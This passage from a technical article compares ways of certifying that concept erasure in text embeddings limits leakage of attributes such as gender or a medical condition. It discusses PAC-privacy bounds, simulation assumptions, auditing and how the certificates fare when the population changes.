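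The variance bound can also be loose. *PACZero* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuning language models, notes that the bound is exact only if the output was already Gaussian before the noise was added. For an output of −1 or +1 with equal probability and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 0.80 nats, although the output contains only 0.69 nats of information. *PACZero* instead calculates the exact mutual information, which is easy for one binary number. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) sets a minimum for the uncertainty that remains about X after the release. Turning that minimum into a limit on leakage requires the entropy of X, which is unknown, so the paper has to estimate it.

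A company that releases several vectors about the same person faces another difficulty. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier results on repeated releases all either require the developer to fix the queries in advance, require a new secret each time, or let the total grow with the square of the number of releases.

The assumption that matters most for erasure is that the developer can sample from D. In a database, the developer can make this true. *SIMD-PAC-DB* runs each query on several randomly sampled versions of the data and treats the choice of version as the secret, so the developer knows the secret's distribution exactly. When the concept to erase is people's gender, the developer doesn't assign it at random. D is then the population whose texts the eraser will process, and a simulation that draws from a stored collection of texts gives a guarantee for that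 collection. An auditor who can run the eraser can repeat the simulation but can't use it to confirm that the collection represents the population.

Xiao and Devadas's limit covers the whole of X. In principle, the developer could apply the simpler algorithm to gender alone by comparing women's outputs with men's and treating everything else about a person as randomness. The algorithm matches the two sets of outputs as closely as it can, then measures the distances. But in 768 dimensions, even two samples of women's vectors would match poorly, so the algorithm would also require a lot of noise after perfect erasure.

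### What happens in a new population?

A certificate from one set of texts may have to cover others, and this is where the assumptions differ most.

| Basis of the certificate | Main assumption | Who can check it | What it bounds | If the population changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outputs | The labelled sample represents the population | Anyone with a fresh labelled sample | Any probe for the named concept | A new sample gives a new limit |
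| Estimated distribution | The sample is representative and X has few values | Anyone with a fresh sample and the definition of the types | Several measures, including maximal leakage and PML | The limit survives changes smaller than the margin |
| Known noise | The code does what the proof describes | Anyone who can read both | Any probe for any concept | The limit on balanced accuracy stays the same |
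| Simulation | The developer can sample from the true data source | Only someone who knows the source | Mutual information and attack success | The developer has to simulate again |

Jovanović and colleagues built a tree on Californian data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, which made the results somewhat worse. Larger changes in the data could worsen them further. One of their trees had a leaf for people over 24 with a degree and a job in management, business or science. In a country where nearly all such people are men, that leaf would reveal their sex. An auditor can foresee this problem by reading the tree's tests, which isn't possible with a neural network.

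The margin around an estimated distribution covers any difference from the estimate, whether from sampling error or a real change. If a developer designs for every distribution within 0.06 of the estimate, and the estimate was exact, the certificate still holds after 3% of the population has moved from one type to another. In practice, sampling error uses up some of that margin.

A simulated certificate can fail badly when the real population differs from the simulated one. Suppose an eraser outputs 1 for people with a medical condition and 0 for everyone else, and 1% of the simulated population has the condition. The variance of the output is 0.0099, so limiting leakage to 0.01 nats requires adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.70. If the developer then uses the eraser at a clinic where half the patients have the condition, the variance is 0.25 and the bound on leakage rises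 to 0.20 nats. The best probe has a balanced accuracy of 76% in both the simulation and the clinic.
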